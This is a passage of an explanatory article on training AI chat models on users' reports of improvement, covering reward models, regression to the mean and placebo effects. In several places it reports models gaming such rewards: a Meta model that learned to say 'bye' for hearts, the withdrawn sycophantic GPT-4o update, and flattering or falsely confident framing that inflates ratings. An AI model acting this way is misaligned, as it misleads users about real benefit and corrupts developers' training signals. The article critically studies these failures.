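# Users' reports of improvement during a conversation as a training signal for AI

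## What is an in-conversation report of improvement, and how does it become a reward?

Companies that run AI chat systems keep training their models after release, and they can train on what users say about their own conversations. A user taps a thumbs-up, fills in a short scale or types a word of thanks, and the developer converts it into a reward, a number that training pushes the model to raise. This is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's responses and training favours the kind they judged better. Those people have mostly been paid annotators working from written guidelines. Users are far more numerous, and they know things about their own situation that no annotator does. But a user who says "it helped" is claiming that something in them has changed, and doctors have long known that such claims can mislead, because patients in clinical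 trials also report improvement after a dummy pill.

An in-conversation report is anything a user says or clicks during or right after a conversation that indicates whether it helped. For example, a user opens a chat about a quarrel at work, and when the system asks for a distress rating, the user gives 8 out of 10. At the end the user gives 5 and adds "thanks, that helped". The ratings and the remark are both reports, as a thumbs-up would be. Software that grades the mood of the user's messages could extract another.

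### Four kinds of report

A solicited rating is one that the developer asks for through the interface, with a thumb, a row of stars or an emoji. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can add to a message by holding a finger on it. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. Such ratings are easy to turn into training labels, with 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart. But a 0 doesn't distinguish users who disliked the message from the many who never thought of reacting.

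Developers could watch users' behaviour instead of asking them, but behaviour is hard to interpret. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies the AI-written summaries that search engines place above their results. A user who then spends a long time on one of the pages below may have found the summary useless, or so interesting that they wanted more. To find out which, the researchers used a pop-up questionnaire with a five-point scale and treated the answers as the true measure of satisfaction.

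Subtracting one rating from the other in a before-and-after pair, like the 8 and the 5, gives a label. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, collected such pairs for a dataset in which trained crowdworkers comforted other crowdworkers by text. The people seeking help rated the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.04 before the chat to 2.14 after it. Liu and colleagues took the fall as proof that the support worked. But they had no comparison group, and they normally admitted a conversation to the dataset only if the rating fell by at least one point. Some raters also got the scale backwards and scored how positive they felt; the team reviewed 130 suspect conversations by hand and revised 92% of them. *FADO* (2022) used ratings gathered this way to train a dialogue model, subtracting the stress level before the conversation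 from the level after it.

A spontaneous remark is feedback that nobody asked for. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They found that 26.5% of the messages were renewed attempts at a request that included feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint, while 1.25% were praise. Users rarely write "thanks, that helped", so a developer who trains a model on spontaneous remarks is using mostly expressions of dissatisfaction. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) use one positive category and four negative ones: the user rephrases the request, points out an error and corrects it, points out an error without correcting it, or asks for clarification. A language model finds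 the remarks and assigns each a category, which can then serve as the label. They also check whether each remark would apply to anyone who asked the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan is expressing a preference that others may not share. Fewer than half of the negative remarks passed this check.

The remaining kind is a change of sentiment that a classifier infers from the user's wording. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) compared users' first three messages with their last three, in conversations with at least six user messages. A small model graded the tone on five levels from very negative to very positive, which the analysts mapped onto a scale from −1 to +1. The change in sentiment is the difference between the first and last scores. On average, the tone became slightly more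 positive. Anthropic used this figure to study its users, but it could also serve as a reward. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) prints the classifier's instructions, which are to ignore the subject and grade only the expressed tone, so "I feel such peace thinking about death" counts as positive. Anthropic cautions that the method captures language, not emotional states, and that people may describe a problem in negative language at the start and discuss it in neutral language later. Gooding and Grefenstette's *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) cites a large analysis of ChatGPT use by Chatterji and colleagues, in which text-based classifiers agreed only marginally with users' own satisfaction ratings.

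Researchers also combine different kinds of signal. In *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025), a conversation with a simulated help-seeker can count as complete once a classifier's emotion score reaches 0.6 and the seeker expresses gratitude.

### From label to reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the standard method into three steps. First, developers train a language model until it can follow requests. Next, they collect people's preferences and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response. Finally, they optimise the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Training needs a reward model because the language model keeps producing new responses that no user has rated. The reward model is usually a language model too, with the layer that outputs words replaced by one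 that outputs a single number.

How developers fit that number depends on the labels. With single labels, the reward model reads a conversation and a response and outputs a probability p that the label y is 1. Fitting minimises

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is small when p is high for responses that got a heart and low for those that did not. Han and colleagues did this with a million examples, each with up to ten turns of history, and oversampled the hearts until they made up a tenth of the data. Labels with more than two values, such as five stars or the 3-point fall in the example, call for regression, where the model predicts the value itself. Gooding and Grefenstette fitted such a model to five-point satisfaction ratings, using only the timing of a conversation and the way its topics moved. Given two conversations, it picked the one with the higher rating 68% of the time.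 A language model that read the full transcript managed 70%, and a combination of both 80%. The reward that training finally uses is thus a prediction of a report, with errors of its own on top of the user's.

Pairwise comparisons work differently. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The usual assumption, named after Bradley and Terry, is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

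where r is the reward model's score and σ is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, and whatever the two responses have in common drops out: the topic, the person's mood that evening, the person's habit of liking everything. Single labels keep all of this mixed in. But a live user normally sees one response, and cannot say how the other would have gone down.

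With the reward model in place, developers train the policy, which is the model itself seen as a rule for choosing responses. The policy writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also charge the policy for drifting away from where it started. In the form given in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a response y to a prompt x earns

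r(x, y) − β[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the current policy, π_ref the starting model and β the price of drift. The charge is there because, as Lambert puts it, the reward is at best a proxy. Han and colleagues added further protection by combining the heart score with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, at weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts.

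A reward can also follow a conversation turn by turn. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, have a language model play the user and update two scores after each reply, both from 0 to 100: negative emotion a, and the quality of the relationship t. The reward for a turn is

½ × (−Δa/100) + ½ × (Δt/100).

On that scale, the fall from 8 to 5 becomes 80 to 50. If it all came in one turn and the relationship did not change, the reward for that turn would be 0.15. A second reward depends on where the conversation ends. It is 0 for no movement, +1 for reaching a target set in advance and −1 for reaching a state that counts as failure. With a target of 30, the user in the example has covered 30 of the 50 points, which gives 0.6 for the emotion part. Training therefore directly maximises improvement in a simulated person's distress.

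### Two methods that learn from ordinary conversations

Most conversations include no rating scale or heart, but two recent methods try to learn from them. Jin and colleagues build preference pairs from messages in which a user tries again and says what was wrong. The model revises its earlier response using the user's follow-up, and the revision is paired with the original as the preferred response. They discard revisions that a reward model scores below the original. The policy then trains on the pairs by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other without a separate round of reinforcement learning. Each pair comes with a summary of the user's tastes, which a language model writes from their past conversations.

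For requests that drew no follow-up, Jin and colleagues sample 64 responses, score them with a reward model that also takes the summary of the user's tastes as input, and pair the best with the worst. Whether or not a request drew a follow-up, the user does not compare the two responses. The users also never saw the responses used in training. The team kept only the users' messages from WildChat and generated new assistant responses with a Llama model, so complaints about ChatGPT's answers appear alongside different answers.

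Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither pairs nor a reward model. They cut conversations into triples: the conversation so far (x), the model's response (y) and the user's next message (o). They then show the same model x and o together, with a note that o is a future message which should guide the answer, and compute how probable each token of the original response has become. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The training signal for token i is

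log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎),

where y₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before it. Suppose a user asks for a plain yes or no on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that they wanted one word. Once the model has the objection in view, the surplus words become less probable, and the update makes them rarer in future. A next message on an unrelated subject hardly moves the probabilities, so it teaches next to nothing.

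Both groups report gains on standard benchmarks. For corrections of this sort the logic is easy to follow, since anyone can check from the text whether an answer was one word long. It is harder to check whether "Thanks, that helped" is true. The rewriting procedure of Jin and colleagues cannot use such a message, because there is no fault to repair. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues would reinforce whatever wording becomes more probable given the thanks, whether or not the user was better off. They acknowledge that follow-ups can reward evasive or misleading responses, and that the method cannot by itself distinguish a sound signal from a harmful one.

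### What a reported change is made of

A developer would like to reward benefit, meaning the difference between how a user fares after the conversation and how the same user would have fared without it. Nobody can observe this difference for a single person, because that person either had the conversation or did not. If the user in the example really fell to 5 but would have calmed down to 6 over the same half hour with a cup of tea, the conversation's benefit was one point, a third of the reported change of three.

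The reported change is better seen as a sum:

**reported change = benefit + change that would have come anyway + expectancy effect + reporting bias + noise**

Change that would have happened anyway covers the natural course of a problem, which is how it changes by itself over time, and regression to the mean, which is the tendency of people selected for an extreme score to score closer to average the next time. An expectancy effect is a change in how someone feels or performs caused by expecting that change. Reporting bias is a change in what someone says about their state when the state itself hasn't changed, as when a polite user feels 6 but says 5. Noise is all haphazard error, including ratings from the raters who read the scale backwards.

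Read literally, the definition of benefit would include some of the expectancy effect, since a user who expected to feel better may really feel better as a result, and might not have without the conversation. The expectancy effect has its own term in the equation because almost any plausible reply can produce it, so it carries little information about which replies to train towards. Benefit in the equation therefore excludes it. The three points in the example might break down as 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + 0 or as 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0, and the user's answers would be the same. Adding the terms is also a simplification, because they can influence one another.

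Three ideas from clinical trials help separate the parts of the sum. Validity is how well a measure tracks what it is meant to measure in a stated use. A control group is a set of comparable people who don't get the treatment being tested, or get something else instead. Randomisation assigns people to groups by chance, so that the groups differ at the outset only by luck. If chance decides who gets the conversation, change that would have happened anyway is equal on average in both groups, and subtracting one group's average from the other's removes it. The effects of expectancy and politeness remain unless people in the control group expect as much improvement and have as much reason to be polite.

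A user's report can be accurate and still not be a valid measure of whether the conversation helped. In *DeepSAGE* (2026), raters compared early and late excerpts from computer-generated counselling sessions. They were instructed not to assume that lower emotional intensity meant better therapy, because clients may disclose stronger feelings once they trust the counsellor. By that reasoning, a user who ends a session with a distress rating of 8 may have benefited more than one who ends with a lower rating.

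Simulation is one way to approximate the comparison needed to show benefit, since a real person cannot be returned to the same moment in a conversation. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) generates several replies at the same point in a dialogue, has a simulated user react to each, and scores each reaction +1, 0 or −1. It then rewards replies that do better than their alternatives. This method compares replies only with each other, so it does not show whether the user needed the conversation at all. Its reliability also depends on how closely the simulated user matches a real one.

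### Why training asks more of a measure than evaluation does

The heart score of Han and colleagues predicted changes in users' hearts well. For each of ten versions of Meta's model, they averaged the score over 10,000 fixed prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users used those versions. However, nobody had optimised any of the ten for hearts.

When the team trained on the score and tested the results in a randomized experiment, hearts rose by 28% in the version that gave the score the most weight. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some users who typed gibberish got repeated farewells. The model also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before, and its helpfulness score dropped by 16%. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because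 people tend to give hearts when they close a conversation on a good note. The reward model therefore gave high scores to "bye", and the policy learned to use it even when a conversation wasn't ending that way.

A report of improvement can be used to evaluate existing models if it rises and falls with benefit across them. If it is used as a training reward, it must continue to track benefit while an optimiser searches for the easiest way to raise it. A model can raise reported improvement by being useful, but also by sounding confident that the user will soon feel better (expectancy) or by being so warm that a low rating would seem rude (reporting bias). OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, since withdrawn, is the best-known case of a model that learned to please users.

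Unlike the other terms, change that would have happened anyway inflates any evaluation that lacks a control group but should matter less in training. A quarrel that fades by itself will fade whichever reply the policy picks, so it gives no reason to prefer one reply over another. This holds only if the reward model compares replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation. Single labels from live traffic don't allow that comparison, so a reply that tends to appear when people are already recovering or saying goodbye gets credit for its timing. For the farewells, Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only where the helpfulness score is already high, though they left this to later work.

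## How much would users have improved without the conversation?

People tend to start a conversation about a problem when it is at its worst, so many of them would soon feel better whatever the reply. Part of that improvement is the problem's natural course, as when tempers cool after a quarrel or a headache passes. The rest is regression to the mean, which can occur even if the problem doesn't change. A distress rating reflects a person's usual level of distress plus anything that raises or lowers the answer at that moment, including a careless tap on the scale. Among people who give very high ratings, these momentary influences have more often raised the answer than lowered it. At the next rating they are equally likely to do either, so the group's average moves back towards its usual level.

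Researchers distinguish spontaneous improvement from regression to the mean in different ways. Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, count regression as part of spontaneous improvement. Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not just spontaneous remission*, use "regression to the mean" only for the effect of measurement error and treat real ups and downs separately. The distinction matters for short conversations because a low mood needs time to lift, but the error in a first rating can be absent from a second taken only five minutes later.

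### Calculating the expected fall

Suppose distress ratings follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and a service sees only people who score above some cut-off. On a second rating, with no help in between, their average should fall by

expected fall = (1 − r) · s · φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)).

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread, and z is the distance from the mean to the cut-off in standard deviations. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of people beyond it. Their ratio, multiplied by s, gives the number of points by which the selected group's average exceeds everyone's. How much of that gap remains at the second rating depends on r, the correlation between the two ratings. If r is 1, the whole gap remains, and if r is 0, the group's average returns to the mean. Troy (2020) explains in *A tutorial on the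 use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* that any correlation short of perfect produces some regression.

If ratings have a mean of 4, a standard deviation (s) of 2 and a correlation (r) of 0.6 between the first and second ratings, a cut-off of 7 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. At that point φ is 0.130 and 1 − Φ is 0.067, so their ratio is 1.94. Users who arrive with a rating above 7 therefore average 4 + 2 × 1.94, or about 7.9. Even without the conversation, they would report an average improvement of 0.4 × 3.88, or about 1.55 points.

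The expected fall depends heavily on r, shrinking to 0.4 points if r is 0.9 and growing to 2.7 if it is 0.3. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) gives a hint of how much people's writing varies. The study used GPT-4o to score three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users on 26 psychological scales, such as neuroticism. Only about 27% of the variation came from stable differences between people, which means a correlation of 0.27 between two posts by the same person. The posts came from different forums, so ratings at the start and end of one chat should correlate more strongly. The other 73% mixes real changes of state with error. There may be a lot of error, since the study's two scoring methods had an average correlation of only 0.06 across the scales. A developer could measure r directly by asking some users to rate their distress twice with no conversation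 in between.

Anyone who knows the average rating of the people who arrive can estimate regression to the mean by multiplying (1 − r) by the gap between that average and the average of the whole population. Englund and Turkiewicz (2021), in *Size of Regression to the Mean in First-Line Interventions for Osteoarthritis*, applied this method to two national exercise programmes for people with painful knees, in Denmark and Sweden, neither of which had a control group. Participants reported that their pain had fallen by 1.3 and 1.0 points on a ten-point scale after a year. Englund and Turkiewicz attributed between 0.2 and 0.6 points, or 15% to 60% of the reported improvement, to regression.

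In 1983 McDonald, Mazzuca and McCabe published an article on how much of the placebo effect is really regression, but their formula used the cut-off instead of the average score of the people above it. In the example, this error would predict a fall of 1.2 points instead of 1.55. Senn (1988), in *How much of the placebo ‘effect’ is really statistical regression?*, corrected the formula and also disputed their remedy, which was to select patients on one measurement and count improvement from a second. The remedy works only if the first measurement correlates as strongly with the final one as with the second, but measurements close together in time usually correlate more strongly. Suppose a chatbot asks for a distress rating twice before it begins, and the first rating correlates at 0.9 with the second but at 0.6 with the rating after the conversation. Counting improvement from the second rating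 then removes 0.4 points of regression and leaves nearly 1.2.

Another weakness of the formula is that it assumes scores follow a bell curve. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, found that the formula matched simulated normal data almost exactly, then tried it on 118 people from the untreated group of a health-coaching study. The 34 with the poorest physical-health scores improved by 8.3 points in three months, but the formula predicted only 3.4 because the scores were skewed. Distress ratings on a short scale can easily be skewed too.

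### What happens to people who get no treatment

Whitney and Von Korff (1992), in *Regression to the mean in treated versus untreated chronic pain*, followed 147 people who sought treatment for jaw pain and 95 who had the same disorder but did not seek treatment. After a year, average pain had fallen by 14.7 points among the treatment seekers and not at all among the others. But the treatment seekers had started out in more pain. Among people with similar starting pain, treated and untreated people improved equally.

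The same thing happens when researchers select bad moments from an ordinary record. Englund and Turkiewicz (2024), in *Regression to the mean for physical function and quality of life*, looked at 547 people in a long-running study of knee arthritis who would have qualified for a typical drug trial at one of their yearly visits. Their score for difficulty with everyday movement was usually about 18, but it averaged 23 at the visit where they qualified. A year later it had improved by 2.5 points, though they had not joined a trial.

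Months pass between measurements in these studies, but a chat may last ten minutes, so a study by Huhn and colleagues that estimated the effect of time itself is especially relevant. The 8,744 patients, all from an internet psychiatry clinic in Stockholm, filled in a questionnaire when they referred themselves and another on the day treatment started. The typical wait was 51 days. Symptoms fell before treatment on all but one of the questionnaires, and for insomnia the fall was more than half a standard deviation. But patients who waited longer improved hardly any more than those who waited briefly. The researchers estimated that the passage of time accounted for 19% of the fall in patients treated for depression and 8% in those with insomnia.

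Huhn and colleagues can't tell what caused the rest. Patients may overstate their symptoms when applying for help, answer differently once they know the questions, or feel relieved after speaking to a clinician. The first two could also affect how chatbot users rate their symptoms, even within minutes. For example, a user who wants to be taken seriously has a reason to rate their symptoms a 9 at the start.

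### An allergy treatment that seemed to harm the mildest cases

Regression also pushes low scores up, which can make a treatment look harmful. *Real-World Effectiveness of Polymerized House-Dust-Mite Subcutaneous Immunotherapy up to 24 Months* (Acevedo Matos, Sierra Salgado and colleagues, 2026) covers 353 patients at an allergy centre in Colombia who received injections against house-dust-mite allergy. The main measure combined symptoms and medication use in a score from 0 to 6, where higher is worse. By the last visit, scores had risen by an average of 156% in the mildest cases and fallen by 37% in the most severe.

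The percentages exaggerate the contrast, because even a small rise from a score near 0 is a large percentage increase. Still, first scores barely predicted last ones. The slope of last scores against first scores was 0.05, where a slope of 1 would indicate stable scores. Whether a patient started at 1 or 4, the expected last score was near 2.

The injections probably did not harm the mild patients, whose quality of life and overall severity ratings improved substantially over the same two years. Acevedo Matos and colleagues attribute the mild patients' results to regression to the mean and a floor effect, since someone who starts near the bottom of a scale has little room to improve on it. Their main analysis therefore included only patients who started at 2 or above. Selecting patients above a cut-off leaves regression from high scores in place, and the measured improvement at two years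 rose from 35% to 48%. Without an untreated group, nobody can tell how much of that 48% came from the injections and how much from regression, and the researchers accept that their design cannot establish cause. A developer who tested a chatbot only on very distressed users, so that they had room to improve, would inflate its results in the same way.

### How much of the placebo response is change that would have come anyway?

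The placebo response is all the improvement in a trial's placebo group, so it includes changes from the natural course of the illness and regression to the mean. Trials that also have an untreated group can show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Krogsbøll and colleagues combined 37 such trials, with 2,900 patients. Untreated patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations, more than half the 0.44 seen in placebo patients. Treated patients improved by 1.01. For depression, the condition closest to what people bring to chatbots, untreated patients improved 35% as much as treated patients, but this figure comes from only 42 untreated patients in three trials.

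Kirsch's *Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety* reports a lower share. In his analysis with Guy Sapirstein, untreated groups improved 25% as much as patients on antidepressants, and placebo groups improved 75% as much, so a third of the placebo response would have happened anyway. However, the untreated groups came from studies of psychotherapy, and their patients may have differed from those in the drug trials. Krogsbøll and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using groups randomly assigned within the same trial. But untreated patients know they are getting nothing, and disappointment may lead them to report less improvement than they otherwise would.

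Other researchers put the share even higher. *The powerful placebo effect* found no evidence of a placebo effect in any of the 15 trials from which Beecher, the first scientist to quantify the effect, had concluded that a placebo alone relieved 35% of patients. It lists spontaneous improvement, regression to the mean and patients' polite answers among the alternative explanations. Anheyer, Bugaj and colleagues (2023), in *No Placebo Effect beyond Regression to the Mean*, reached a similar conclusion about how far patients with high blood pressure in the lungs can walk in six minutes.

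The evidence on software is similar but less direct. In *Magnitude of the Digital Placebo Effect and Its Moderators*, a meta-analysis of digital placebos, anxiety improved more in groups that started out more anxious. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, but more anxious people also have more room to improve for other reasons.

### Rising sentiment in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's 2025 study of the tone of users' messages had no comparison group. From about 4.5 million conversations with Claude over two weeks in April, the company identified 131,484 in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or roleplay. It left roleplay out of the analysis of tone. Tone became slightly more positive on average, but the changes clustered around zero, and the most common result was no change.

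The company wrote that it could not claim lasting emotional benefits or draw causal conclusions about people's lives. But it called the absence of clear negative spirals "reassuring" and wrote that this suggested Claude generally avoids reinforcing negative emotional patterns. The researcher Miles McCain repeats both points in Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025).

The data make it unlikely that users' language often becomes much more negative during these chats. The claim about reinforcement is harder to support because it concerns Claude's effect on users' mood, which can't be measured without estimating how their mood would have changed otherwise. If these users' tone would have risen by 0.10 on Anthropic's scale had they spent the same time writing in a diary, but rose by only 0.05 with Claude, then Claude would have reduced their improvement, and the study would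 still have found a small improvement. Anthropic chose conversations about personal troubles, which comes close to choosing them for their negative tone, since people often seek counselling when they feel worse than usual.

The requirement of at least six user messages also affects who is in the sample. It excludes anyone who gave up in frustration after two exchanges, and users who found the chat useful may be more likely to continue it. A controlled study would need to address both problems, for instance by randomly assigning people to Claude or a diary and measuring everyone's mood after the same interval, including those who had stopped.

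### Which comparisons cancel it in training

To improve a model, developers need to know which of two responses, or two models, helps users more. If they assign users at random, any change that would have happened anyway is the same on average in both groups, so it cancels out in the comparison. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions of Meta's model, so such changes do not explain the rise in hearts.

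Randomisation does not reduce the noise in individual users' reports. In the worked example, users who arrive above 7 would fall by 1.55 points on average with no help, but individual changes would vary with a standard deviation of about 1.6. A single user's report is therefore very weak evidence of which model was better, and a developer would need roughly 1,000 such users per model to detect a difference of 0.2 points by the usual statistical standards.

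Pairwise comparisons within one conversation also cancel out the user's starting state. Starting state becomes a problem when developers collect single labels from different users who were not assigned responses at random. A model that responds to context will use some strategies mostly with very upset people, who have more room to improve.

Suppose a chatbot has two strategies, a breathing exercise that lowers distress by 0.5 points and questions about the problem that lower it by 1.0. Half of its users start with a distress score of 8 and half with a score of 5. With a population mean of 4 and r = 0.6, as before, a score of 8 would fall by 0.4 × (8 − 4) = 1.6 points without the conversation, and a score of 5 would fall by 0.4 points. The chatbot gives the exercise to 80% of the more distressed users and 20% of the others, and asks everyone else questions.

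| Average, in points of distress | Breathing exercise | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fall that would have come anyway | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| Reported fall in the chatbot's logs | 1.86 | 1.64 |
| Reported fall if chance chose the strategy | 1.50 | 2.00 |

In the logs, the exercise looks better than the questions, although it does half as much good. A reward model fitted to these labels without the starting ratings would score the exercise higher, and training would make the policy use it more. If the reward model were also given those ratings, it could learn that users report more improvement with the questions at both starting levels (2.6 against 2.1 for users who start at 8, and 1.4 against 0.9 for those who start at 5). In practice, the text often shows the user's starting state only partly.

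A reward model does less damage if it only gives higher scores to distressed users. When the policy chooses among responses to the same message, they all get the same bonus, so the ranking doesn't change. The bonus does harm when developers compare scores across users, for example by training the policy to imitate the conversations with the largest reported falls in distress. If a conversation needed a fall of 2 points to qualify, the average user who starts at 8 would qualify with either strategy, and the average user who starts at 5 would qualify with neither. The policy would then imitate conversations with very upset users, including those that used the weaker strategy. Liu and colleagues' emotional-support dataset carries the same risk, because it normally required a fall of at least one point.

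There is evidence that a user's state affects both feedback labels and reward model scores. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that in one large collection of chats, both positive and negative feedback tended to follow less specific prompts, so the label depends partly on how the user asked. Harry and colleagues gave reward models identical responses paired with different user profiles. The scores changed with the profile, and one model most favoured the same vulnerable user that another most penalised. Researchers at Meta have also found that reward models can give too much weight to how satisfied a user already was.

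Even pairwise choices do not remove every difference between users. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers people who write their own prompts and then pick one of two answers. What they want influences both the prompt and the choice. A reward model may therefore learn that a certain kind of prompt calls for a certain kind of answer, when the pattern comes from the people who write such prompts.

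If random assignment isn't possible, a developer can take each user's reported improvement, subtract the fall expected from their starting rating alone, and use the result as the label. In the example, this recovers the true benefits, 0.5 and 1.0. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists corrections of this type for pain trials, alongside control groups and repeated measurements before treatment. Health researchers adjust for starting values inconsistently. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes* (Bouka, Pagkalidou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 observational studies of changes in weight, blood pressure and similar measures. Of these, 49% adjusted for the starting value, 44% did not and 7% reported both analyses, and few justified their choice.

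For a chatbot, the correction requires the mean rating and the correlation between earlier and later ratings among people who had no conversation. It can only adjust for what the starting rating captures. Two users may both rate their distress as 8, one after a quarrel that will be over by morning and the other after months of depression. If the policy responds differently to them, its response to the user who quarreled will still look more effective than it was.

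## How do expectation and politeness change what users report?

Correcting for a user's starting rating doesn't remove the expectancy effect or reporting bias from a reported change. The expectancy effect makes a hopeful user feel calmer, while reporting bias leads a polite user to report an improvement they don't feel. The developer's logs can show the same ratings in both cases.

Medical researchers also struggle to separate real improvement from politeness. Gruszka, Burger and Jensen (2019), in *Optimizing Expectations via Mobile Apps*, note that patients sometimes report milder symptoms to please a clinician, and that they are more prone to biased answers when the clinician is warm. They discuss a trial of 262 patients with irritable bowel syndrome in which a practitioner's warmth, active listening and confident remarks about the treatment affected the results. The patients' answers alone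 can't show whether the warmth eased their symptoms or made them reluctant to disappoint someone they liked.

### The same drug, with and without the patient's knowledge

In an open-hidden experiment, all patients get the same drug, but only some know when they are getting it. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from this knowledge. *Overt versus covert treatment for pain, anxiety, and Parkinson's disease* (2004) calls this difference the placebo component of the treatment, although nobody takes a placebo.

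*Justice for Placebo* (Knezevic, Sic and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-hidden experiment with 30 anxious patients who had just had surgery. All of them received a benzodiazepine, a sedative, but only some knew about it. Two hours later, anxiety scores had fallen significantly among the patients who knew and had not changed among those who didn't. With so few patients, the experiment could easily have missed a modest chemical effect, but knowing about the drug clearly made a large difference to the scores.

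It is less clear that knowing made a large difference to the anxiety itself. Patients who have been told they are about to get a sedative also know which answer the staff hope for, so the design can't separate the effect of expectation from reporting bias. Behaviour is somewhat better evidence than ratings here. The same researchers gave morphine to 42 patients after chest surgery and later stopped it, telling only some of them. By the tenth hour, 14 of the patients who knew had asked for more, compared with 6 of those who didn't. People rarely ask for a painkiller to be polite, but hearing that the morphine has stopped may itself prompt a request.

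Brain scans provide stronger evidence that expectations can change the feeling itself. A team led by the neurologist Ulrike Bingel gave 22 healthy volunteers the opioid remifentanil while applying painful heat, as HealthDay's *Placebo Effect May Work in Reverse* reports. The dose stayed the same and only the volunteers' expectations changed. According to *Ya Gotta Believe*, pain ratings averaged 39 when the volunteers expected relief. When they wrongly believed the drug had stopped, their ratings averaged 64, no different from their ratings without the drug. Activity in brain areas involved in the intensity of pain followed the same pattern, which politeness would not easily explain.

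Being more certain of getting a drug does not always bring more relief. In *Opioid analgesia alters corticospinal coupling along the descending pain system*, volunteers who knew they would get remifentanil reported no more relief than those who thought they had a 50% chance of getting it. Knezevic and colleagues describe a study of 35 people with Parkinson's disease in which a placebo released the most dopamine in patients who believed they had a 75% chance of getting the real drug, and less in those who believed the chance was 100%.

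Researchers can test the effect of expectation without a drug by hiding what an exercise is for. In *Employing open/hidden administration in psychotherapy research* (Tondorf, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2017), two groups of students wrote online about their most traumatic experience for 20 minutes on three consecutive days. The researchers told one group that the writing would improve their mood in the long run, and the other that their mood would influence how they wrote. A control group wrote nothing. A week after the writing ended, the groups did not differ. By day 46, positive feelings had risen in both writing groups. The average score for negative feelings had fallen from 12.8 to 11.4 in the group told that writing would help, but had risen from 12.1 to 12.9 in the other writing group.

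The difference is modest and comes from 112 students who completed every questionnaire, after the researchers excluded 30 people for writing too little. It still matters for chatbots, because a chatbot that suggests an exercise nearly always explains what it is good for, and some of the exercise's effect may come from that explanation.

### Do people who expect therapy to work do better?

Patients who expect more from psychotherapy tend to improve a little more. *Predictors of Change in Patient Treatment Outcome Expectation During Cognitive-Behavioral Psychotherapy* (Vîslă, Constantino and Flückiger, 2021) cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 81 patient samples by Constantino and others. The meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.18 between early expectations and later outcomes (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.22), which means the two measures share about 3% of their variation.

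Even this small correlation doesn't necessarily mean that expecting to improve helps patients improve. Among the 80 anxious patients whom Vîslă and colleagues studied themselves, the more depressed ones expected less from therapy, and severe depression could hold back recovery whatever a patient expects. Differences in treatment may also explain part of the link. In *Treatment expectations but not preference affect outcome in a trial of CBT* (2017), a trial of talking therapy and exercise for pain, 36.6% of the patients who expected to improve had a good outcome, compared with 15.0% of the others. Their odds of a good outcome were 3.3 times as high, but this ratio fell to 2.0 after the researchers adjusted for which treatment each patient received, apparently because some of those who expected to improve had been given a better treatment.

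Expectations can also affect people by changing what they do. Constantino, Ametrano and Greenberg (2012), in *Clinician Interventions and Participant Characteristics That Foster Adaptive Patient Expectations for Psychotherapy*, describe a study of anxious patients in which those who expected more from therapy completed more of their homework, and those who did the homework became less anxious. A chatbot might similarly lead a user to talk with an estranged colleague by persuading the user that the talk will go well.

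Constantino and colleagues also list ways of presenting a therapy that raise people's expectations of it: saying that it is new and has been tested in clinical trials, describing successful cases, and using technical terms instead of everyday language. A language model can easily present any advice it gives in these ways, whether or not the claims are true.

### When belief follows improvement

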